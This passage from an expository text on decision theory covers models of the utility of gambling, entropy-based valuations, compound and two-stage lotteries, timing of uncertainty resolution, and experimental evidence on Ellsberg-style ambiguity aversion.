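A more general approach subtracts a cost of gambling whenever someone compares a sure outcome x with a gamble P. (In this section, a gamble is a lottery with at least two possible outcomes.) Let W be the value each would have if gambling didn't matter, and C the cost. The person takes the sure outcome if

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P).

If C can be any function of x and P, the formula can fit any pattern of choices, including circular ones, because we can set C high enough whenever the person takes the sure outcome and low enough whenever they take the gamble. Amos Tversky complained in 1967 that the idea, though appealing, led to no testable predictions.

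Fishburn (1980), in *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling*, restricted the cost enough to derive the model from axioms, and the economist Ulrich Schmidt did so independently in 1998. Diecidue and colleagues combine and extend their results. In their model, a gamble that gives outcomes x₁, ..., xₙ with probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ has the value

p₁u(x₁) + ... + pₙu(xₙ),

and a sure outcome x has the value v(x). The functions u and v can differ. If v(x) is larger than u(x), the person gives x extra value when it is certain.

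They prove that a person's preferences fit this model exactly when they satisfy three axioms:

- The person can rank all lotteries, sure or risky, and the ranking is transitive.
- If the person prefers gamble P to gamble Q, they also prefer a mixture of P with R to a mixture of Q with R in the same proportion, provided that P, Q and R are all gambles.
- A continuity axiom holds, with additional technical conditions for sure outcomes that are better or worse than every gamble.

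The second axiom is independence without its application to sure outcomes, and this restriction is the main change from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

As in the casino example, we can measure a person's u by comparing gambles only with other gambles. To measure v, we look for a gamble that the person finds as good as a given sure outcome. If u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, and the person finds £40 for certain as good as a 60% chance of £100, then v(£40) = 0.6.

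The two functions share a scale. If we multiply u by a positive number and add a constant, we must do the same to v, so we can compare the size of v(x) − u(x) with other differences in utility. The exception is a sure outcome that the person prefers to every gamble. Its v must be above every value of u, but the person's preferences don't determine how far above. An example is the person who would rather tell the truth for nothing than lie for the largest available prize.

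### The Allais choices and the price of the explanation

Diecidue and colleagues apply the model to Allais's choices with larger prizes. Suppose someone has $10,000 in the bank and their utility for a sure gain of x dollars is

v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000).

This makes v($1 million) about 4.62 and v($5 million) about 6.22. The person mildly dislikes gambling, so u(x) = 0.95v(x).

| Option | Value |
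|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.59 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.48 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 4.49 |
| $1 million for certain | 4.62 |

The person picks the $5 million gamble in the first pair and the sure million in the second, which is Allais's pattern. The sure million is chosen only because v applies to it. Valued by u, it would score 4.38, less than the gamble. Any reduction of more than about 2.4% gives the same choices, so the dislike of gambling could be weaker than the 5% used here.

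The same approach can explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that u is below v for small and moderate amounts and above it for very large ones. Such a person pays to avoid ordinary risks but enjoys hoping to win a million.

A serious drawback of this explanation is that it implies people will sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option. A gamble that pays $5 million with probability 1% and $1 million otherwise stochastically dominates a sure $1 million, because it can't turn out worse and might turn out better. But the gamble's value is 0.01 × 5.91 + 0.99 × 4.38, or about 4.40, and the sure million's is 4.62. The person turns down a free chance of another $4 million because accepting it would turn a certainty into a gamble. They would do the same for any chance of the larger prize below about 15%.

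Other numbers would not remove the problem. Diecidue and colleagues prove that, if preferences in the model respect stochastic dominance, the person is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Take any outcome x and suppose that some outcome y is better. A gamble that gives y with probability ε and x otherwise must be at least as good as x for certain, so

εu(y) + (1 − ε)u(x) ≥ v(x).

This holds for every positive ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the left side approaches u(x), and so u(x) ≥ v(x). Now suppose that some outcome z is worse than x. A gamble that gives z with probability ε and x otherwise can't be better than x for certain, so

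εu(z) + (1 − ε)u(x) ≤ v(x),

and letting ε shrink gives u(x) ≤ v(x). For every outcome that has both something better and something worse, u and v are therefore equal.

Only the best and worst outcomes remain, if they exist. The second inequality allows v to exceed u for the best outcome. Lowering its v to match u changes no choice, because getting the best outcome for certain is still preferred to every gamble that might give something worse. The same argument, reversed, applies to the worst outcome.

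The proof uses only one property of the expected-utility formula, which is that a gamble's value approaches u(x) as the chance of getting anything other than x approaches zero. Rank-dependent utility also has this property, so adding a separate value for certainty to it leads to the same conflict. Diecidue and colleagues speculate that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a problem of this kind when they wrote of a contradiction.

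A love of gambling conflicts with dominance too. Some casino visitors bet X on odd and X on even in the same spin of a roulette wheel, which has the numbers 0 to 36. Zero counts as neither odd nor even, so they lose 2X on zero and get their 2X back on every other number. The combined bet can lose money but can't win any.

Let v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, which means that gambling of any kind is worth one extra unit of money. The double bet has the value

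(36/37) × 1 + (1/37) × (1 − 2X) = 1 − 2X/37,

and not betting has the value v(0) = 0. With a stake of 5 on each side, the bet is worth about 0.73 and the visitor plays. With a stake of more than 18.5 on each side, they stay out. Putting the whole 2X on odd would also be worth 1 − 2X/37 to this visitor. The model with these functions therefore explains why someone would make the double bet but gives them no reason to prefer it to a normal one.

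Violating dominance can be reasonable. If a person could have a sure sum immediately but would have to sign a contract to get the gamble, the gap between v and u might be the cost of the contract. The description of the outcomes would then be incomplete, and including the contract in it would remove the violation.

It can also be unclear which outcome counts as better when applying dominance, because u and v may rank outcomes differently. Diecidue and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred certain death to certain severe impairment after a stroke, but preferred a 25% chance of impairment to a 25% chance of death when the alternative in both cases was full recovery.

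### A dislike of risk and a dislike of casinos

In Diecidue and colleagues' model, people who like or dislike gambling itself violate independence but still satisfy same-distribution indifference. The value of a lottery depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities, which also determine whether it is a gamble or a sure thing. The coin bet and the die bet are therefore both worth ½u(£100) + ½u(£0).

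The person from earlier loses 0.1 in utility by visiting a casino, whereas another person loses 0.1 by taking any gamble. Both are otherwise risk-neutral, with a utility of x/100 for £x.

| Option | Dislikes casinos | Dislikes gambles |
|---|---|---|
| £100 for certain, by bank transfer | 1 | 1 |
| £100 for certain, at a casino | 0.9 | 1 |
| 50% chance of £100, by bank transfer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% chance of £100, at a casino | 0.4 | 0.4 |

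A person who dislikes casinos and a person who dislikes gambles make the same choices if all the gambles are at a casino and all the sure sums arrive by bank transfer. Their choices differ once we vary the place and the risk separately. Only the person who dislikes casinos distinguishes between options with the same distribution.

However, the person who dislikes gambles violates independence. They prefer £45 for certain, worth 0.45, to a 50% chance of £100, worth 0.40. Now suppose they get what they chose only if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise. The first option becomes a 50% chance of £45, worth 0.225 − 0.1 = 0.125, and the second becomes a 25% chance of £100, worth 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so they now prefer the second. The person who dislikes casinos would not reverse their preference if every option were at a casino, because 0.1 would be subtracted from the value of every option.

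The phrase "utility of gambling" covers both attitudes. Le Menestrel's account of Allais's choices belongs with the dislike of casinos, since he treats gambling as a feature of the process and keeps independence for consequences. To tell which attitude someone has, we would need to offer them the same lottery in more than one way, because choices between lotteries described only by prizes and odds can't show it.

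### When splitting an event changes the value

Other models of the utility of gambling do violate same-distribution indifference. Luce, Ng and colleagues (2008), in *Utility of gambling II*, value a gamble by a weighted sum of utilities plus a term based on entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. For events with probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ, the standard version is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + ... + pₙ ln pₙ).

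J. R. Meginniss added an entropy term to expected utility in 1976. Entropy is zero if one event is certain and largest if all the events are equally likely.

It matters whether the entropy is that of the prizes or of the events that lead to them. In the companion paper, *Utility of gambling I* (2008), which covers gambles without given probabilities, the extra term depends on the events and their subjective weights. For gambles with given probabilities, Luce and colleagues assume that events underlie the probabilities. Splitting one winning event into two with the same prize changes the list of events, so it can change the value of the gamble even though the probability of each prize stays the same.

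Rommeswinkel (2019), in *Procedural Mixture Spaces*, identifies an assumption that excludes this effect. He splits von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule 3:C:b, by which a draw in two steps equals a single draw with the same final probabilities, into two parts. The first allows us to regroup the steps of a draw, multiplying the probabilities as usual. The second, which is the assumption that excludes the effect, is that a mixture of *a* with itself is *a*, so a coin toss that pays £100 on either heads or tails is the same as £100.

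Rommeswinkel drops the second part and keeps the first, along with independence, continuity and a complete, transitive ranking. The value of getting a with probability m and b otherwise must then take one of two forms. The simpler is

mU(a) + (1 − m)U(b) + qH(m),

where H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) is the entropy of the draw and q is a constant, positive for someone who likes draws and negative for someone who dislikes them. The other form raises the probabilities to a power and changes the entropy term to match.

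Let U(£100) = 1, U(£0) = 0 and q = −0.1. A coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails has a value of 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.431. Suppose heads instead leads to a second toss that pays £100 either way. This splits heads into two events with probability 1/4 each, so the entropy rises from 0.693 to 1.040 and the value falls to about 0.396, even though both games give a 50% chance of £100.

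This person still treats the coin bet and the die bet alike if each has one winning event and one losing event. But the die bet wins on 2, 4 or 6, and someone who counts those as three events will value it differently from someone who counts "even" as one. An actual second toss is part of the process and may be worth caring about. When only the description of the die changes, the difference in value looks more like the framing effects that Tversky and Kahneman found. Experimenters have reported effects from splitting events, and *Violations of coalescing in parametric utility measurement* (Glöckner, Renerte and Schmidt, 2020) notes that these effects can explain violations of expected utility.

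Rommeswinkel's formula can also produce Allais's choices, even though it satisfies independence. Rommeswinkel uses prizes of 100 million and 500 million. Here their utilities are 1 and 1.3, and q is still −0.1.

| Option | Expected utility | Entropy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million | 1.02 | 0.380 | 0.982 |
| 11% chance of 100 million | 0.11 | 0.347 | 0.075 |
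| 10% chance of 500 million | 0.13 | 0.325 | 0.097 |

With the entropy term, the first gamble no longer ranks above the sure prize, but the term is nearly the same for the last two options and doesn't reverse their order.

The usual proof that these choices violate independence treats the sure 100 million as an 11% chance of 100 million mixed with an 89% chance of 100 million, so that it shares an 89% chance of 100 million with the gamble. That step is invalid here, because this person values a draw between two identical prizes at only 1 − 0.1 × 0.347, or about 0.965. So this person and the one with separate functions u and v make the same Allais choices but violate different assumptions.

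The entropy formula also violates stochastic dominance. Value does not drop suddenly between a certainty and a gamble, but entropy rises very steeply as soon as a draw is no longer certain. With the numbers above, adding a chance of 500 million to a sure 100 million lowers its value unless that chance is at least about one in eight.

### Keeping dominance and giving up transitivity

Models with separate utility functions for certainty and risk can imply that people choose a dominated option. Bleichrodt and Schmidt, in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*, consider this a serious weakness, because few people knowingly make that choice. The models imply such choices only when a sure outcome is compared with a gamble that can't turn out worse, or can't turn out better, and dominance is easiest to see in those comparisons.

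In a 2002 model, a person evaluates both options with one utility function, u, if both are gambles, and with another, v, if at least one is certain. The idea is that a sure option makes people more aware of the risk in the other one.

Suppose u(x) = x and v(x) = √x. In the version of Allais's choices with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, the first choice includes a sure option, so v applies. The sure $2,400 is worth 48.99 and the gamble is worth 0.33 × 50 + 0.66 × 48.99, or about 48.83, so the person takes the sure sum. The second choice is between two gambles, so u applies. A 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 825 and a 34% chance of $2,400 is worth 816, so the person takes the chance of $2,500.

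If u and v rank outcomes in the same order, this person respects stochastic dominance. Each comparison uses the same utility function for both options, and a dominated lottery never has the higher expected utility under an increasing function. The person also remains indifferent between actions with the same outcome distribution, because the choice depends only on the two distributions.

It does not keep transitivity. Bleichrodt and Schmidt give an example with the same functions. Let P be an even chance of 100 or nothing, and Q an even chance of 81 or 9.

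- Between P and Q, the person uses u. P is worth 50 and Q is worth 45, so they choose P.
- Between Q and a sure 30, they use v. Q is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 3 = 6 and the sure 30 is worth about 5.48, so they choose Q.
- Between the sure 30 and P, they again use v. P is worth ½ × 10 = 5, so they choose the sure 30.

If u and v rank outcomes alike, the only way to exclude all such cycles is to return to expected utility. Bleichrodt and Schmidt therefore offer the model mainly as a description of behaviour. They cite experiments that found cycles of this kind, but also evidence that people want to correct their circular preferences once someone points them out. (Regret theory, which compares the results of the two options state by state, allows cycles for a different reason.)

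A person could also follow Diecidue and colleagues' model except when they notice that one option dominates the other, and then choose the dominating option. That would produce cycles too. Someone might prefer a sure sum to Q, and Q to P, but choose P over the sure sum because P clearly can't turn out worse than the sum.

### Valuing each prize separately

Dominance causes problems well beyond the utility of gambling. In *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, Mononen considers anyone who, in a limited sense, ignores what two lotteries have in common. Suppose two lotteries have the same list of probabilities and share a prize with the same probability. Replacing that prize with another in both lotteries doesn't change the person's preference between them, as long as neither the old prize nor the new one appears elsewhere in the lotteries.

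This condition is much weaker than independence. It doesn't apply to the Allais choice with a sure million, because a certainty and a gamble have different lists of probabilities. The model with separate functions u and v satisfies it, because the condition covers only gambles and the model applies u to all of them. The original version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which multiplies the utility of each prize by a weight that depends only on that prize's probability, also satisfies it.

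Mononen proves that, for money prizes, anyone who satisfies the condition and respects stochastic dominance maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes that the person's ranking is complete and transitive, that more money is better, and that a strict preference remains after small enough changes to all the prizes. In outline, the condition makes the value of a lottery a sum of separate contributions, one from each prize. A prize of £100 with probability 1/2 can be split into two prizes with probability 1/4 each. If both are slightly above £100, the new lottery must be at least as good as the original by dominance, and if both are slightly below, it can't be better. As the two prizes approach £100, their combined contribution must therefore approach that of the original prize. So a prize with probability 1/2 contributes twice as much as the same prize with probability 1/4. Repeating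 the argument shows that every prize's contribution is proportional to its probability, so the value of a lottery is its expected utility.

A small departure from proportional weights is enough to give a worse lottery a higher value. Suppose a probability p has weight p^0.9 and utility is the amount of money. A 50% chance of £100 is then worth about 53.6. A 25% chance of £100 with a further 25% chance of £99 is worth about 57.1, although it is clearly worse. If the £99 becomes £100, the two prizes merge and the value falls back to 53.6. Merging preserves same-distribution indifference, but it makes the value fall suddenly when a prize improves by £1. The entropy models don't merge equal prizes, so the two 25% chances of £100 can still count separately.

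Mononen also shows that a standard continuity assumption can replace dominance in the proof. This assumption, which theorists often treat as a mathematical convenience, requires preferences to change smoothly as prizes and probabilities change together. The model with separate functions violates it. As the £41 falls towards £40, an even chance of £40 or £41 approaches a sure £40, but the gamble's value approaches u(£40) rather than v(£40), the value of the sure £40.

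Rank-dependent utility avoids the conflict by dropping the condition about shared prizes, because the weight it gives a prize depends on which other prizes are better. The evidence on that condition is mixed. Mononen cites a 2020 experiment by Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger that supports the condition, and a review by Michael Birnbaum that reports violations of both the condition and stochastic dominance.

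## Does it matter how, and in how many stages, the chance is produced?

Someone can get a 50% chance of £100 from a single coin toss or from a series of draws. They may learn the result today or in a year, and may know the odds or only have a hunch about them. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, rule 3:C:b and the notation ensure that none of these differences affects the value of the chance.

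### Tickets for further lotteries

In a two-stage lottery, the first draw awards a ticket for an ordinary lottery, and the second determines what that ticket wins. In *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, Segal (1990) observes that people often violate reduction but seem to satisfy compound independence, the condition that replacing one of the tickets with a better one, while changing nothing else, improves the two-stage lottery.

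Reduction and compound independence together imply the ordinary independence axiom. Suppose L is better than M. By compound independence, a coin toss that awards a ticket for L on heads and for N on tails is better than the same toss with M in place of L. By reduction, each toss is as good as the one-stage mixture with the same final probabilities. So the mixture of L with N is better than the mixture of M with N.

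Reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility. But as Segal points out, either reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any ranking of one-stage lotteries. For example, someone who ranks one-stage lotteries by their median can satisfy reduction by working out the final distribution of a two-stage lottery and taking its median. They can instead satisfy compound independence by taking the median of each second-stage lottery and averaging those medians.

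Suppose a person keeps compound independence but drops reduction, and the only prize is £100. This person values a two-stage lottery by taking the square root of each ticket's chance of winning and averaging the results. If the first stage always awards a ticket with a 50% chance, the value is √0.5, or about 0.71. If the first stage is equally likely to award a certain win or a certain loss, the value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of £100, but this person values the second only as much as a plain 25% chance, which is worth √0.25 = 0.5.

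Segal also developed a theory that satisfies a condition he calls time neutrality, which means that it makes no difference whether all the chance lies in the first stage or all of it in the second. The theory applies rank-dependent utility at each stage, first to the tickets and then to the lottery that awards them. If the weighting function is w(p) = p² and £100 has utility 1, a 50% chance of £100 is worth 0.25, whichever stage it comes in.

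The value falls if the chance is spread over both stages. Suppose the first stage gives a certain win with probability 1/4, a ticket with a 50% chance of winning with probability 1/2, and a certain loss with probability 1/4. The certain win has weight (1/4)² = 1/16. The 50% ticket has weight (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 1/2 and is worth 0.25. The total is 1/16 + 1/2 × 0.25, or about 0.19, less than the 0.25 for a plain 50% chance.

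The table gives the plain chance of £100 that each person finds as good as the two-stage lottery.

| Tickets awarded at the first stage | Averages square roots | Rank-dependent at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| always a 50% chance | 50% | 50% |
| certain win (1/4), 50% chance (1/2), certain loss (1/4) | 36% | 43% |
| certain win (1/2), certain loss (1/2) | 25% | 50% |

Both people violate same-distribution indifference, since all three lotteries give a 50% chance of £100. The person with rank-dependent utility also violates the ordinary independence axiom when choosing among one-stage lotteries with several prizes, but the person who averages square roots can satisfy it.

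Reduction also matters in game theory, because when two players both choose their moves at random, their draws together form a compound lottery. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) gives conditions under which a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, exists even if players do not reduce such lotteries.

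### Learning early or late

Stages often happen at different times. Suppose someone tosses a coin today for a prize of £100, payable in a year, and can announce the result now or on the day of payment. The prize, its date and the odds are the same in both cases, but one person may want to know at once, while another may prefer to spend the year hoping.

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, derive a rule for people who distinguish between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. With two dates and one payment at the end, we can write it as

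Σ μᵢ φ(Σ pᵢ(x)u(x)).

Here μᵢ is the probability of receiving news i today, and pᵢ(x) is the probability of outcome x after that news. The inner sum is an ordinary expected utility. The function φ converts it into a value for today, and the outer sum averages those values over the news that might arrive. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) calls this temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and describes it as a generalisation of expected utility.

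Let u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. If the announcement comes today, the coin toss is worth ½φ(1) + ½φ(0). If it comes in a year, the toss is worth φ(½). So the shape of φ determines when the person wants to know:

- If φ is a straight line, the two values are equal and the rule is ordinary expected utility.
- If φ is concave, like the square root, φ(½) is the larger and the person prefers to learn late. With the square root, the values are 0.71 for late news and 0.5 for early news, as in the example with the tickets.
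- If φ is convex, like the square, the person prefers to learn early. Early news is worth 0.5 and late news only 0.25.

The last of these preferences is strong enough that this person would rather have a 50% chance of £100 and know the result today than have a 70% chance and learn the result in a year. The delayed 70% chance has a value of only 0.7² = 0.49 to them. Judged by outcomes alone, the lottery they choose is stochastically dominated.

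People may also want early news because they can use it. Someone who finds out today what they will earn next year can adjust their spending, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would pay to find out early for that reason. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, a person can care about when they get the news even if they cannot use it.

Time neutrality excludes this kind of preference. The person with rank-dependent utility at each stage is indifferent between learning everything today and learning everything in a year. They dislike partial news, such as hearing today that their chance is still 50% when they might have heard that they had won or lost.

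### Two urns

Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments concern the source of a chance. In the two-urn version, an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls replaces the fair coin, and a second urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) describes the same typical pattern, in which people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn whose proportions they know.

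No probabilities fit these choices if the person just wants the best chance of winning. Preferring red from the known urn to red from the unknown urn implies that the unknown urn's chance of red is below 1/2. The same preference for black implies that its chance of black is also below 1/2, but the two chances must add up to 1.

The argument doesn't rely on the independence axiom, so it also applies to people who make Allais's choices. Earlier derivations of subjective probability assumed independence or the sure-thing principle, so they implied expected-utility preferences as well as probabilities. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (Machina and Schmeidler, 1992) derives probabilities from choices without assuming or implying expected utility. Roughly, a person thinks one event more likely than another if they would rather receive the better of two prizes when the first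 event happens and the worse when the second does, provided that this preference doesn't depend on what the prizes are or on what they receive if neither event happens.

Economists call a person *probabilistically sophisticated* if they have a probability for every event, rank actions only by the outcome distributions those probabilities imply, and respect stochastic dominance. Such a person is indifferent between actions with the same outcome distribution, calculated from their own probabilities instead of given ones. The rank-dependent maximiser who makes Allais's choices can be probabilistically sophisticated, but a person who makes Ellsberg's choices cannot.

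We can explain Ellsberg's choices in two ways. The first is that the person has no single probability for red in the unknown urn. In the maxmin model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a set of probabilities and values each bet using the one that is worst for that bet. If the chance of red could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour is as good as a bet with a known 30% chance of winning. This person does not violate same-distribution indifference, because a bet on the unknown urn has no single distribution to compare with the known urn's 50-50.

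Alternatively, the person may think red and black are equally likely in both urns but care which urn the chance comes from. Amos Tversky and Peter Wakker called this source preference. A person who finds a 50% chance from the unknown urn only as good as a 30% chance from the known urn makes the same choices as the person with a range of probabilities. But this person does violate same-distribution indifference, because they believe all four bets give a 50% chance of $100.

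Choices between the two urns can't distinguish these explanations, because both imply Ellsberg's pattern, in which a bet on each colour is worth as much as a known 30% chance of winning.

A different bet can test part of the first explanation. Suppose someone draws a ball from the unknown urn, puts it back and draws again, and the bet wins if the two colours match. If a fraction r of the balls is red, the chance of winning is r² + (1 − r)². This is 50% when r is 1/2 and higher otherwise, so the bet is never worse than a known 50% chance. A person who still prefers the known chance either dislikes the source or hasn't worked out the odds. Jabarian (2022) presents an experiment on this kind of behaviour, in which people may avoid ambiguity (unknown probabilities) by choosing risky options that are "objectively" worse for them.

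### Is an unknown urn a compound lottery?

In 1987, Segal proposed that people see the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery, in which the first stage determines how many balls are red and the second draws a ball. In his account, people have probabilities for both stages but do not reduce them to a single probability of winning. For example, someone might value a bet by averaging the square roots of its possible chances of winning. If they think the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, they value a bet on it at 0.5, against 0.71 for the known urn. People would then prefer the known urn because they fail to reduce compound lotteries, and the preference should disappear in those who do reduce them.

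Halevy tested this on 142 people at the University of British Columbia. Each person bet on a colour in each of four urns of ten balls and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer drew a buying price at random, and the person sold if that price exceeded their own. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 participants and 20 dollars for the other 38.

| Contents of the urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
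|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| unknown mixture | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| 0 to 10 red, each number equally likely | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| all red or all black, equally likely | 0.95 | 7.74 |

Three of the urns give a known 50% chance of winning, and a person who reduces compound lotteries must set the same price for all three. Only 23 people did so, and 22 of them also set that price for the unknown urn. Of the 119 who did not, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the half-and-half urn. Part of this association comes from 17 people who priced every bet at exactly half the prize, perhaps because they calculated the average payout or because it was a round number, but the association remained strong without them.

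People who failed to reduce the two stages to one did so in different ways. Averaging square roots ranks the half-and-half urn first, with a value of 0.71, then the urn with an evenly spread mixture at 0.65 and the one-colour urn at 0.50. Rank-dependent utility at each stage makes the half-and-half and one-colour urns equally good and the evenly spread mixture worse. Halevy assigned 58 people to each of these patterns. The equal split is less certain than it looks, because 47 people gave orderings that matched no theory exactly and he placed them by allowing for error. But he classified people without using their prices for the unknown urn, and within each group those prices were related to the others as the corresponding theory predicts.

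Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp suggest that people dislike the one-colour urn because they apply a rule learned from situations with more than one draw. Suppose someone draws twice from an urn, replacing the ball after the first draw, and a bettor wins £1 for each red ball. The half-and-half urn pays £2 with probability 1/4, £1 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. The one-colour urn pays £2 or nothing, each with probability 1/2. A risk-averse person has good reason to prefer the half-and-half urn, and may still prefer it when there is only one draw, even though both urns then give the same chance of winning.

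*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a weaker connection. Its participants were 209 students in France, 124 of them at an elite engineering school, and the prize was €50. In one study, 115 of the students valued a simple 50% chance of winning, three compound lotteries with the same overall chance, and a bet on an urn of unknown composition.

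| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| people who reduced compound lotteries | 23 | 17 |
| of these, not neutral about the unknown urn | 1 | 4 |
| people neutral about the unknown urn | 28 | 30 |
| of these, did not reduce compound lotteries | 6 | 17 |

All four people who reduced compound lotteries but disliked the unknown urn were engineers. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against the idea that anyone who can do the arithmetic will be indifferent between the urns. The 17 neutral people who did not reduce are harder to interpret, because a person had to give four options exactly the same value to count as reducing, and a single mistake would put them in the other group.

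The other 94 students valued simple and compound lotteries with a 1/12, 1/2 or 11/12 chance of winning. On average, they valued the simple lotteries €0.36, €1.20 and €2.23 more, respectively, than the corresponding compound ones, so their dislike of compound lotteries grew with the chance of winning. They valued lotteries that settled everything at the first stage €0.66 less on average than simple ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Average behaviour was therefore consistent with time neutrality, although Halevy's results suggest that opposite patterns can cancel out in an average.

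### Teaching people to multiply

Correlations can't show whether people dislike compound lotteries or just can't work them out. In *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024) tested this with an experiment on 130 students at the University of Hamburg, excluding those on mathematical courses. They taught half the students how to calculate the final probabilities of a compound lottery, and the other half some Dutch grammar.

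The experimenters then measured attitudes with matching probabilities. A matching probability is the known chance of winning that a person finds as good as a bet on an event. The experimenters found one for a bet on the event and another for a bet against it. If a person is neutral about the source, the two add up to 100%, whatever the person believes about the event. Any shortfall measures their aversion to the source. In the example with Ellsberg's urns, two matching probabilities of 30% leave a shortfall of 40 percentage points.

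| Average shortfall, in percentage points | Taught Dutch | Taught reduction |
|---|---|---|
| compound lottery, all mixtures equally likely | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| compound lottery, mixtures not equally likely | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| unknown mixture of coloured stones | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| share price on the Hong Kong stock exchange | 26.2 | 21.4 |

Teaching removed most of the aversion to compound lotteries but left most of the aversion to unknown probabilities. Aversion to the unknown stones was closely related to aversion to the compound lotteries only among the students who had learned Dutch, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.71 for the two lotteries. Among the students who had learned to reduce compound lotteries, the correlations were about zero and 0.12.

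Wu and colleagues conclude that people who can't calculate the odds of a compound lottery dislike it because they see it as another case of unknown odds. They reject Segal's reverse explanation, that people dislike unknown odds because they fail to multiply the probabilities of the stages.

This is the best evidence that a preference between one stage and two is mostly a mistake, at least in the laboratory. But with 65 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect on aversion to unknown probabilities. That aversion fell by 4 or 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Students may also have taken the lesson to mean that only the final probability ought to count. The compound lotteries resolved within one session, so the result is little evidence about people who would rather wait a year to learn the outcome.

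Later work supports the idea that complicated odds feel like unknown ones. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, De Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025) found that people undervalue options they consider complex. Their tasks included evaluating compound lotteries, updating beliefs and judging images. The effect was larger in people who both disliked Ellsberg's unknown urns and felt unsure of their own answers. De Clippel and colleagues describe complexity as a form of "internal ambiguity".

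However, people do not always prefer known odds. *An experiment on outcome uncertainty* (Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued payoffs of uncertain size more optimistically under ambiguity than under compound risk.

The way experimenters pay people can also conceal an aversion to unknown odds. Many experiments, including those of Wu and colleagues and of Abdellaoui and colleagues, pay for only one choice, picked at random. Someone who bets on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black in another then has an even chance of winning overall, as in Raiffa's gamble. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as a single problem in this way. Halevy avoided this difficulty by paying for all four bets. But he acknowledges that drawing a random buying price, as his method does, adds a stage to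 the lottery, so stated prices may be inaccurate for people who violate reduction.

### How many people care only about the distribution?

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic sophistication without using urns. They reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times. One account would pay out, and each had its own price in every round. People knew that account 2 would pay out with probability 1/3, but for accounts 1 and 3 they knew only that the probabilities added up to 2/3.

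Nothing in the instructions favoured account 1 over account 3, so the natural probability for each is also 1/3. A probabilistically sophisticated person with these beliefs is indifferent between holding 60, 30 and 10 tokens in accounts 1, 2 and 3 and holding the same amounts in any other order. Ellsberg's pattern can appear here too. Suppose someone buys most tokens in account 2 even when account 1 is cheaper, and still does so when account 3 is cheaper instead. The first choice makes sense only if account 1 has a probability below 1/3, and the second only if account 3 does. Both can't be true, because the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

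The alternative model allows people to put extra weight on the worse of the two unknown accounts. The value of a portfolio is

⅓u(x₂) + ⅔[αu(lower) + (1 − α)u(higher)],

where x₂ is the payment from account 2, and "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger payments from accounts 1 and 3. If α is 1/2, this is expected utility. If α is larger, the person dislikes depending on which unknown account pays.

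Almost nobody makes 50 perfectly consistent choices, so Dembo and colleagues scored each model by how much of each budget a person could be wasting if the model is to fit their choices. A score of 0.9 means the model fits if the person wastes up to 10% of each budget. Probabilistic sophistication scored higher for 44.8% of people, the model with extra weight scored higher for 42.9%, and the two tied for the rest. One participant put nearly equal amounts in the two unknown accounts in almost every round, so their payment hardly depended on which of the two accounts paid. For this person, expected utility scored 0.66 and the model with extra weight scored 0.85.

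A higher score may reflect only a small difference in fit. Probabilistic sophistication also has some advantage because it allows any increasing utility function that treats the three accounts alike, while its rival must have the form above. When the rival fits someone better, the choices again don't show why. That person might weight the worse account more heavily because they have no definite probability for account 1, or because they think its probability is exactly 1/3 but would rather not rely on it.

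## Does it matter how an action's results line up with those of the alternative?

A person who chooses one bet over another may regret the choice if the other bet wins. How much they regret it depends on what the bet they chose paid on the same event. Someone who takes this into account may prefer one of two bets with the same outcome distribution, even if they don't care where the chance comes from or how many stages the bets have.

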